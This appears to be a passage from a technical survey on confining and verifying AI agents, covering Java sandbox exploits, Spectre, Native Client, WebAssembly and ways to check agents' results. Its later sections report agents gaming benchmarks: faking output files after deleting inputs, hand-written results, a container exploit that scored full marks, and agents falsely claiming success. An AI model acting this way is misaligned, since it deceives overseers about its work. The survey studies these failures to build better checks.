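By 2013, criminals were attacking Java more than any other software, according to Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute. In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 published exploits, discarded those that didn't work and merged duplicates. Of the 61 that remained, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two made the machine unusable.

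Many of them tricked trusted library code into acting for the attacker. Some methods in the library judged only their immediate caller instead of the whole stack. An attack could use one as follows:

1. The applet finds a trusted class that will call any method on request.
2. Through it, the applet calls `Class.forName`, which loads a class by its name. The immediate caller is trusted, so the applet can load a class that is off limits to it.
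3. The applet uses that class to define a new class with full rights.
4. The new class sets the Security Manager to `null`.

In nine exploits, a flaw in one line, `m.invoke(this, args)`, made the first step possible. The programmer evidently expected the line to call methods only on the object `this`. But Java ignores that argument if `m` is a static method, which belongs to a class rather than an object, so the line could call any static method in the library.

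Only nine of the 61 exploits used type confusion or a related weakness in how Java rebuilds stored objects. The language's basic rules were thus exploited less often than the library that used them to control access. More than 20 exploits abused methods that raised a caller's privileges implicitly, and only four abused methods that did so explicitly. These counts describe published exploits, 52 of which came from one security company, so the proportions partly reflect what its researchers looked for.

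Repairs often blocked one way of exploiting a weakness without fixing the weakness itself. Java 7 at first barred applets from four packages, and a version of Java 8 barred them from 47. An exploit for a 2013 flaw still worked, with minor changes, on a version from 2016.

### How seldom anyone used it

The Security Manager could also confine ordinary programs, but few developers tried. Java left it off by default, and OpenJDK explains why it mostly stayed off. A developer who wanted a program to read files only in one directory also had to list every other permission the program needed, such as writing files or opening connections, because the Security Manager refused anything not on the list. Stack inspection also required developers to give their own code every permission its libraries needed, unless the libraries set the flag correctly. The easiest solution was to grant `AllPermission`,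 which allows everything.

Coker, Maass, Ding and colleagues studied programs that did use the Security Manager. Developers often misunderstood it, and harmless programs didn't need its full flexibility. Adding two rules that restricted changes to the Security Manager and increases in privilege stopped a representative sample of Java 7 exploits without breaking harmless programs. Java was therefore less secure because of flexibility that hardly anyone used.

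Supporting the Security Manager also took labour. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, report that over 1,000 library methods had to check for permission and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, as in the time-zone example. OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and received hardly any complaints. Java 24 permanently disabled it, and a later version will remove the remaining interface, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs from outside, with containers, virtual machines or seccomp.

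Peter Firmstone, a Java developer, objected to the plan in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, citing the principle of least privilege, under which code should have only the rights it needs. OpenJDK's maintainers also had an interest in the outcome, because they had to maintain the mechanism. But the lack of complaints is good evidence that few people relied on it.

### From the script engine to one process per site

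Early browsers ran all pages in a single process and relied on the engine that executes JavaScript to keep them apart. Around 2008, several browsers began displaying pages in separate renderer processes with few rights. A page that exploited a flaw in the renderer could no longer install software on the machine. But pages from different sites still shared renderers. A malicious page could embed a page from the user's bank, and only checks inside the renderer kept the malicious script from reading the bank's data.

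In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that reads memory without breaking any rule of the language. A simplified version uses code like this:

```
if (i < a.length) {
  x = b[a[i] * 4096];
}
```

If `i` is too large, the program correctly skips the middle line. But before the comparison finishes, the processor predicts from earlier rounds that `i` is in range and starts running the line. `a[i]` then reads memory beyond the end of `a`, which might hold a byte of a password. The value of that byte determines which part of `b` the processor copies into its cache, a small, fast memory. When the processor detects the wrong prediction, it discards `x` but leaves the cache as it is. The script then times a read from each part of `b`, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

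Spectre undermined the idea that a correct language implementation keeps secrets. Wingolog's *spectre and the end of langsec* (2018) called it the worst blow yet to language-based security. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine V8, moved both to process isolation. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), they concluded that such flaws on current hardware "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality", a conclusion quoted in Duo's *Software Alone Can't Fix Spectre Class Flaws*.

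Browser makers had already tried making the clocks available to scripts less precise, but attackers could build other clocks. They had also changed compilers to block the wrong guesses, but this slowed some programs by up to 15% and didn't cover every variant. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the design Chrome adopted instead, in which each renderer process handles pages from only one site. If a page from one site embeds a page from another, the two run in different processes. A more privileged browser process holds the cookies and passwords and tries to withhold other sites' data from each renderer. A script can still use Spectre to read its own process, but that process should contain little worth stealing.

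Google changed almost 450,000 lines of code to do this. To measure the cost, Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Chrome's desktop users in October 2018:

| | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
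| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

Total memory grew by only 9% to 13%, because each process had less to do. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Memory use can grow far more for a single page, and one that needed ten processes used 89% more. On phones, Chromium limited the protection to sites where users enter passwords (*Recent Site Isolation improvements*, 2019).

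Reports of ways to bypass the separation between sites fell from nine in the six months before site isolation launched to two afterwards, though these small counts may partly reflect where researchers were looking. Site isolation doesn't protect images from other sites, and some timing attacks work between processes. It also relies on the kernel and the hardware, which had Spectre-like flaws.

### Native Client

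A browser can also run machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, if it checks the code first. Google published a system for this, Native Client, in 2009. On ordinary PCs, machine instructions vary in length, and a program can jump into the middle of one. The processor then reads the remaining bytes as different instructions, perhaps including a forbidden system call. A checker that reads the code from top to bottom would miss these instructions.

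Native Client therefore required code to follow strict rules of form. No instruction could cross a boundary between blocks of 32 bytes. A jump to an address computed during the run had to come in a fixed pair of instructions:

```
and  eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp  eax
```

The `and` sets the last five bits of the address to zero, so the jump can land only at the start of a block, where the checker has also read the start of an instruction. The rules banned system calls, and programs could reach the outside only through fixed entry points into trusted code. On 32-bit PCs, a processor feature kept the program's reads and writes within its own region of memory. The checker could be small, a few hundred lines of C, because it only had to test the code's form, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such tests. Programmers had to recompile their software with special tools, and most agents can't require that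 for the programs they find on a machine.

Google also put the whole process in an outer sandbox rather than rely on the checker alone. In 2015, Google researchers Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien showed that the checker could be bypassed using Rowhammer, a hardware flaw in which reading certain memory locations very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring ones. They flipped bits in instructions that the checker had already approved, which turned safe jumps into unsafe ones and let the program make system calls directly. In 2017, Google announced that it would retire Native Client on the web in favour of WebAssembly.

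### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact code format that all major browsers support. Compilers can produce it from C, Rust and many other languages, and people also run it outside browsers. This complete module in its text form does the job that the `out` object did in JavaScript, adding a line to one file:

```
(module
  (import "env" "append" (func $append (param i32 i32)))
  (memory (export "memory") 1)
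  (data (i32.const 0) "passed\n")
  (func (export "run")
    i32.const 0
    i32.const 7
    call $append))
```

The module has a linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero, with the text `passed` and a line break in the first seven. The function `run` puts the text's position and length on a stack and calls `append`. The host, the program that runs the module, supplies `append`, which reads the seven bytes and adds them to a file.

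Before a module runs, the host validates it by working out the types on the stack at every instruction, as Java's verifier does. Without the line `i32.const 7`, `append` would receive one number instead of two, and validation would fail. A single pass is enough because WebAssembly has only nested blocks and loops, with no arbitrary jumps. The code and return addresses are outside linear memory, so a module can't overwrite them.

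A WebAssembly instruction can read or write only the module's own linear memory, or one that the host shares with it, and a read beyond the end stops the module with an error called a trap. Many hosts can do this check with almost no slowdown. In the original version of WebAssembly, an address is the sum of a 32-bit number and a fixed 32-bit offset, so it can't reach past 8 gigabytes. The host reserves that many addresses and makes the unused ones inaccessible, and the processor raises an error if the module tries to access them.

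WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file or a connection. A module can act outside itself only through its imports, as with Monty's host functions, and a harness can list them without examining the code. But the list doesn't fully show what the imports do, because the host's own code determines their effects. For example, a function that deletes the file whose name is stored at a given position in memory has the same type as `append`, since both take two numbers and return nothing.

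### What the proofs cover

Andreas Haas, Andreas Rossberg and colleagues published WebAssembly's exact definition in 2017, at about the time browsers adopted the language. The definition consists of step-by-step rules, like Smoosh's, but it leaves far less behavior open than the shell standard does. Implementations may differ in only a few ways, such as the exact bits of an invalid number and whether a request for more memory succeeds.

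The definition comes with a soundness theorem, which states that a valid module never reaches a state that no rule covers. Every run continues, finishes or traps, and every instruction gets values of the types that validation predicted. In 2018, Conrad Watt rewrote the definition in the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to check each step of his proof of the theorem. In the process he found several mistakes in the official specification, which its editors corrected. The proof covers every valid module, which testing could not do.

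The theorem does not cover mistakes inside a module. Suppose a C program that converts Ana's notes is compiled to a WebAssembly module, and one note is longer than the space the programmer reserved for it. The extra text can overwrite other data in linear memory, such as the name of the output file. The module then calls its imported function for writing files with a name that the note's writer chose. The theorem still holds, because every access stays within linear memory. In 2020, Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed that some old attacks of this kind work better in WebAssembly than in ordinary programs. For instance, Linux normally stops a program from overwriting its constants, but linear memory has no read-only parts.

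The theorem also covers only the language, not the software that runs it. A host usually compiles modules to machine code, and the compiler can have bugs. In March 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used host, reported that its compiler sometimes miscalculated addresses on ordinary PCs. A valid module could read and write about 34 gigabytes beyond the start of its memory, far past the 8 gigabytes reserved for it. VeriWasm, a research tool from 2021, guards against such faults by checking the compiled machine code, much as Native Client's checker did.

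The definition also doesn't cover Spectre, because it leaves out caches and time. Mike West's *Post-Spectre web development* includes WebAssembly among the kinds of web content that can read any data in their process. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* advises running untrusted JavaScript or WebAssembly in a separate process from sensitive data. A valid module can also loop forever, so the host needs a time limit.

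### What carries over to agents

Java's sandbox was easiest to get right when it had eight packages to guard, and a WebAssembly module can have even fewer imports. A small interface was enough for an applet, which needed little more than a window and a connection to its own server. But an agent is useful because it reaches the user's files and programs. To run `make`, a module would need imports for reading and writing the project and for starting compilers and scripts, and these would let it do nearly as much as the system calls they replaced. As with TACIT, a small interface therefore suits tasks that need few outside programs.

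When precise permissions were hard to write, Java developers granted everything, as many users of Claude Code did when they allowed every `python` command. Agents might do better, because a language model can write the list of permissions. In OpenJDK's *Run-time configurable sandboxes* (2015), a mailing-list discussion, the developer of a tool for Java's sandbox wrote that the sandbox was practically impossible to use by hand but very handy when tools did most of the work. The rules that a language model derived for ActPlane are an early sign that having a model write them can help, although they also interfered with some harmless work.

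Site isolation in Chrome could separate processes by site because the web already assigned data to sites, and a page's address shows which site it belongs to. An agent on Ana's computer has no such division to rely on, since every file belongs to her. Running the agent in a separate process doesn't protect her photographs until someone decides that the task doesn't need them.

The lesson from Spectre applies more directly, because a harness that runs the agent's code inside its own process keeps its access keys and other users' data in the same memory as that code. A language model that follows an attacker's instructions could write the timing attack or exploit a compiler fault. Timing attacks take effort, and the published tests of TACIT didn't try one, so nobody knows how likely this is. Keeping secrets in another process adds little overhead compared with a query to the model.

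Supporters of the process boundary can read this record as support for their view. Java's maintainers gave up on confining code inside the runtime and recommend using the operating system's confinement instead. Chrome stopped relying on its script engine to separate sites, and Native Client had an outer sandbox from the start. Even Cloudflare, which runs many customers' scripts in shared processes, has since 2021 moved scripts that look malicious into their own processes, according to Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*.

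Supporters of the language boundary can answer that Java failed because of its particular design. Any code could name any file, and safety depended on a correct check in each of 1,000 methods. A capability-safe language doesn't need these checks, because code can't open a file it hasn't been given. Browsers also still use a language boundary. Inside each renderer, the script engine still restricts what a page may do, with far finer rules than a process could enforce without excessive overhead. WebAssembly, which is built around a language boundary, has spread to billions of devices.

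The evidence for the process boundary is stronger where the code may be hostile and secrets are at stake, because Spectre defeats even a perfect language implementation. The Java exploits are weaker evidence against confinement by language, since most of them went through the library's permission system. An outer sandbox can also be combined with TACIT's rules about confidential text, which a process boundary can't express.

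The choice between confinement by language and by process hardly matters for `make clean`. If Ana compiled `make`, a shell and `rm` to WebAssembly, with imports that reach only `/home/ana/game`, the command would delete her source code but not her photographs, just as under Landlock.

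## Whether the code did what was asked

The shell's built-in command `true` does nothing and reports success. It breaks no rule that forbids effects, whether a text filter, a capability-safe language or the kernel enforces the rule. To exclude it, a specification must state what the run has to achieve.

### What a full specification adds

Full correctness takes a postcondition, a frame condition and termination, which means that the program stops.

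A program that runs forever has no end state, so the relation between its starting and end states is empty and can't violate a postcondition. The program would therefore meet every specification that didn't require termination. To rule this out, a full specification also requires the program to stop whenever it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. In practice, a harness's time limit takes the place of this requirement.

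The frame condition makes many prohibitions unnecessary. If a run changes only the files that the postcondition names, it can't delete Ana's photographs, so they don't need a separate rule. But a frame condition on files doesn't stop a program from reading a secret key and sending it over the network.

### Renaming Ana's pictures

Suppose Ana has a directory with two pictures, `cat.jpeg` and `old cat.jpeg`, and a web page, `index.html`, that displays them. She tells an agent to "rename every .jpeg file to .jpg". Let before(n) and after(n) be the contents of the file called n before and after the run, or "none" if there is no such file. The postcondition is:

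```
for every file b.jpeg that existed before:
  after(b.jpg)  = before(b.jpeg)
  after(b.jpeg) = none
```

An agent would probably write this script, in which `${f%.jpeg}` is the file's name without its ending:

```
for f in *.jpeg; do mv "$f" "${f%.jpeg}.jpg"; done
```

It meets the postcondition in Ana's directory. Now suppose the directory also contains `cat.jpg`, a different picture. `mv` overwrites it with `cat.jpeg`, and Ana loses a picture. The postcondition still holds, because `cat.jpg` now has the contents that `cat.jpeg` had, and no clause mentions the picture that used to be there. The frame condition covers it:

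```
for every file n that existed before and doesn't end in .jpeg:
  after(n) = before(n)
and no new names appear except those in the postcondition
```

No script can satisfy both clauses, because the postcondition requires `cat.jpg` to hold one picture and the frame condition requires it to hold the other. The specification needs either a precondition that no picture shares its base name with another file ending in `.jpg`, or a rule for such pairs, like adding a number to the new name. Only Ana can choose the rule, but a harness can check the precondition before the run and prompt her if it fails.

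Other plausible scripts fail in other ways:

| Script | What happens | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | nothing changes | postcondition |
| the loop above with `cp` instead of `mv` | the old names remain beside the new ones | postcondition |
| the loop above without quotation marks | `old cat.jpeg` keeps its name | postcondition |
| `for f in *; do mv "$f" "${f%.*}.jpg"; done` | `index.html` becomes `index.jpg` | frame condition |
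| the loop above, if `cat.jpg` exists | the picture in `cat.jpg` is lost | frame condition |
| the loop with `mv -n`, which never overwrites, repeated until no `.jpeg` file is left, if `cat.jpg` exists | the script never stops | termination |

The agent's first script violates no part of the specification in the original directory, but it breaks Ana's web page because `index.html` still refers to the old names. A more thoughtful agent would have updated the page, and that change would have violated the frame condition. Ana could exempt `index.html`, but only if she thought of it when writing the specification.

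### Tests that people write

Users rarely write conditions like these, but many software projects already have tests, and a harness can run them after the agent finishes. SWE-bench measures agents this way. Each task is a real bug report, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original fix.

These tests could reject correct repairs as well as accept wrong ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 and marked 61.1% as having tests that could reject valid solutions. The developers kept 500 of the sounder tasks as SWE-bench Verified, but a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

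In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong solutions among 4,487 agent runs that had passed their tests. For each run, a language model listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the solution might have missed, and wrote new tests for them. It kept only tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed, and a second model discarded any test that checked for something the description didn't require. A run that failed any of the remaining tests counted as wrong.

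| Benchmark | Passing runs | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

One task required a compressed snapshot, but its tests checked only that the result was shorter than another file. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of the compressed data until it was short enough, which made the file impossible to decompress. More often, the code was wrong because it overlooked a case, such as assigning a list to itself in reverse order.

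A language model decided what each description required, so the 34.4% figure depends on how it interpreted them. But separate evidence supports the high figure for DeepSWE, whose tests engineers wrote to avoid such gaps. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from the reference solutions, and the tests for 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks still gave full marks.

### Postconditions that a model writes

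A language model can derive a postcondition from the request itself. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, 2023) gave models descriptions of 164 small Python functions and had them write assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. An assertion counted as correct if the reference solution satisfied it in every test. The researchers also measured completeness, the share of faulty versions of the function that the assertion rejected. Completeness matters because an assertion that is always true is correct but useless.

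When the prompt called for simple assertions, 77% of GPT-4's were correct, and the correct ones rejected 52% of faulty versions of the function on average. When it called for everything the function should do, only 63% were correct, but those rejected 85%. Nearly half of the simple assertions included a check on the type of the result, such as "this is a whole number", and type checks rejected only 27% of faulty versions. The assertions caught 64 of 525 historical bugs from large Java projects.

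Even a wrong assertion can be useful to a person. One description called for a function that removes duplicates from a list. GPT-4 wrote one assertion for keeping a single copy of a repeated number and another for removing every copy, so the programmer could see that the description was ambiguous.

Later work identified two weaknesses. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) points out that a correct postcondition still causes false alarms if its precondition is missing. For a function that returns a number's largest prime factor, a model wrote that the result must divide the number evenly. CrossHair, a program that searches for violations, then reported a bug in a correct implementation because no precondition excluded the number 1, which the function was never meant to receive. The rule that `cat.jpg` must not exist beforehand is the same kind of missing precondition. The assertions were also often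 partial, so *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tests whether models can write complete ones, and *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) scores newer models, including GPT-5, on correctness and completeness together.

Agents' tasks are harder to specify than functions because the result is the state of files or a database, which can be reached in many ways. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked each to write, for every task, a program that would accept all valid solutions and reject all others. They ran these checkers on 4,993 solutions the models hadn't seen, including unusual valid ones and attempts to fool a checker. Each model's checkers rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only between 21% and 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers were the best overall, rejecting 94.6% of the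 invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of the valid ones. On tasks where the result is a state, the average model's checkers accepted 27.7% of the valid solutions.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, at least 88% of each model's wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. One task was to submit a credit-card application for a customer. GPT-6 Astra's checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query about past disputes. The model had tried the checker on its own sample solution, which didn't use that query, but never got that solution to pass either. A model that misunderstands a task usually repeats the misunderstanding in its own tests.

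Zhang and colleagues did better by giving the model GLM-5.2 more guidance. Their system gives it a description of the evidence the checker will receive, a library of domain rules, and nine principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Its checkers' agreement with the official verdicts on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary harnesses. Without the nine principles, agreement fell to 0.25 because the model added checks that rejected correct work. On Terminal-Bench, even the improved checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

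### The state a run leaves behind

Terminal-Bench, which measures agents on command-line tasks, does not check how an agent reached its result. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of a task: an instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. When the agent stops, the benchmark runs the tests on the container as the agent left it. For Ana's request, such a test could pass whether the agent did the renaming with `mv`, Python or a compiled program. The agent's own report is not checked either. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can write that a booking is cancelled without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did.

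The tests still cover only what their author thought of. Zhang and colleagues took the correct final state of 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and damaged it in simple ways, for example by shortening a file or multiplying a number by 1.1. On six tasks, the tests accepted a result that was actually wrong. On τ²-bench, the tests for 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one solution that was wrong in a small way, such as skipping one required step. On another 23, an agent that did nothing got full marks. These were airline tasks in which the agent was supposed to leave the database unchanged, so comparing the database before and after couldn't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing.

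State-based tests also reject correct work, often because of something outside the solution. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes a task in its first version that required downloading a YouTube video. A solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its protection against automated downloads. A time limit can also make a correct solution fail. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrated each task's time, processor and memory limits, and fewer runs now end in a timeout.

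### Passing without doing the task

A test that runs on the agent's machine depends on an environment that the agent can change. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, because each benchmark ran its tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify and relied on the tests' printed output. Yin and colleagues excluded all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks they considered, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. According to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), an audit of five public terminal benchmarks found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks without doing the intended work.

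Agents sometimes aim at the check instead of the task. *Tmax* (2026) reports on a model that had to extract figures from financial documents and deleted the documents by accident. The model then created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the results table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. The run scored 0, so the test was good enough in this case. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a fluid-flow simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing and instead calculated known solutions printed in the task's specification. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the score couldn't distinguish them from the 134-line program.

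Benchmark maintainers now check how agents get their results as well as the results themselves. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, submissions must include a full record of each passing run, and a run that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, scores 0. Its maintainers also run an agent that tries to cheat on new tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent is told to leave alone, and records whether the agent opens it. This method doesn't detect other kinds of cheating.

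More often, perhaps, an agent fails and reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state they left behind. On τ²-bench, agents claimed success in 3% of failed telecom tasks but in 45% to 48% of failures in some other domains. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the rate was 75.8% among runs in which a coding agent explicitly reported its status. Language models were poor at spotting these false claims because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many. Security faults can also go unnoticed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs on two collections of security tasks.

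### Judging a script without running it

Some scripts can't be run safely as a test. For example, a command that restarts a company's servers can't be tested on a copy of the files. *ScriptSmith* (Aggarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues) therefore uses language models to judge Bash scripts from their text. A syntax checker first rejects malformed scripts. A model then describes what the script does without being given the request. It next compares this description with the request in two separate comparisons, one for similarities and one for differences. If either comparison finds a deviation, a model explains the mistake and rewrites the script.

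Four experts judged 153 scripts written this way and called 42% of them fully correct before any rewriting. The system's verdicts matched theirs in 61% of cases with a small Llama 3 model as judge and in 54% with a larger one, which had also written the scripts. These results are weak, because calling every script wrong would have matched the experts in 58% of cases. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

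They would still lack information about the machine's state. The obvious renaming script matches "renames all .jpeg files to .jpg", but its text doesn't show whether `cat.jpg` already exists.

The study also compared the experts' judgments with a benchmark that ran the same scripts and checked their output. The benchmark accepted only 27% of the scripts, partly because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a script that printed the right IP address with a few words of explanation. In some cases, the benchmark's expected answer was wrong. The experts' interpretation of some requests also differed from the one the benchmark used, such as whether "disk usage" of a directory should include a line for each subdirectory.

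### Specifying first or reviewing afterwards

A silent failure is a wrong result without an error message. Althoubi's verifier tries to catch such failures before a command runs. Some researchers think nobody can write down a user's intent well enough in advance, so someone has to review the result. Ana's broken web page supports this view, and so does the bug that SaSh missed, where the user wanted only a list of packages.

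Yao and colleagues report the best numbers for this view. On three benchmarks, they had a model write additional tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, before it had seen any agent's work. These tests caught 13.4% of the faulty runs found by the full audit, and an earlier method for strengthening tests in advance caught 9.9%. When the model also examined up to three runs per task and reused the resulting tests on the other runs, it caught 72.4%. Most of the faults depended on how a particular solution worked, so the tests for them had to be written with that solution in view.

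The comparison has limits. The full audit examined every run, so the comparison measures agreement between two methods that both look at results. Only about half of the runs that failed the reused tests had failed the full audit, a mismatch that Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to vague task descriptions. The reviewing model also had a reference solution, which Ana doesn't have.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from eight weeks of running one agent system in production. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of silent failure, though the checks blocked 87% of known failures from recurring. A person reading the output was the best detector. The paper counts only failures that happened, however, so it would miss any new kind that a test had prevented.

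Other researchers argue that a full account of the user's intent isn't needed because partial postconditions catch most silent failures. For Ana's request, two one-line checks could test that no name ends in `.jpeg` after the run and that the directory contains as many files as before. With a time limit, these checks catch five of the six faulty scripts in the table, missing only the one that turned `index.html` into a picture. They would also miss an agent that deleted the pictures and created empty files under the new names, as the model in *Tmax* did with its documents.

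Some partial checks rarely raise a false alarm. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with online services that report success but return a wrong answer, for instance because they ignored a filter. Suppose an agent queries a shop for the number of orders from France. The harness also queries the number of orders from elsewhere and the total number of orders, then checks that the orders from France and elsewhere add up to the total. If the shop has 1,000 orders and ignores the filter, all three answers are 1,000 and the check fails. A service that applies its filters properly passes unless an order arrives between the queries. The check does not depend on why the agent wanted the number.

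*Outcome Monitors* (2026) used checks on outcomes to alert agents to failed tool calls and show them ways to recover. This helped agents from three companies in two environments, mostly when the fault would otherwise have blocked the task. Detecting failures that the checks can't express remains an open problem.

None of these studies measures what share of silent failures in everyday agent work a few partial checks would catch. The claim that they would catch most looks too optimistic for software tasks, where tests written in advance with access to the reference solution caught about one fault in seven. It is more plausible for simpler operations on files and records. Review has a weakness too, because people who approve one request after another stop reading them carefully, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

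The two views differ less about failures someone has already seen. After Ana opens her web page and finds two broken pictures, she can add a check that every picture named in `index.html` exists, and the harness can run it after every later command.
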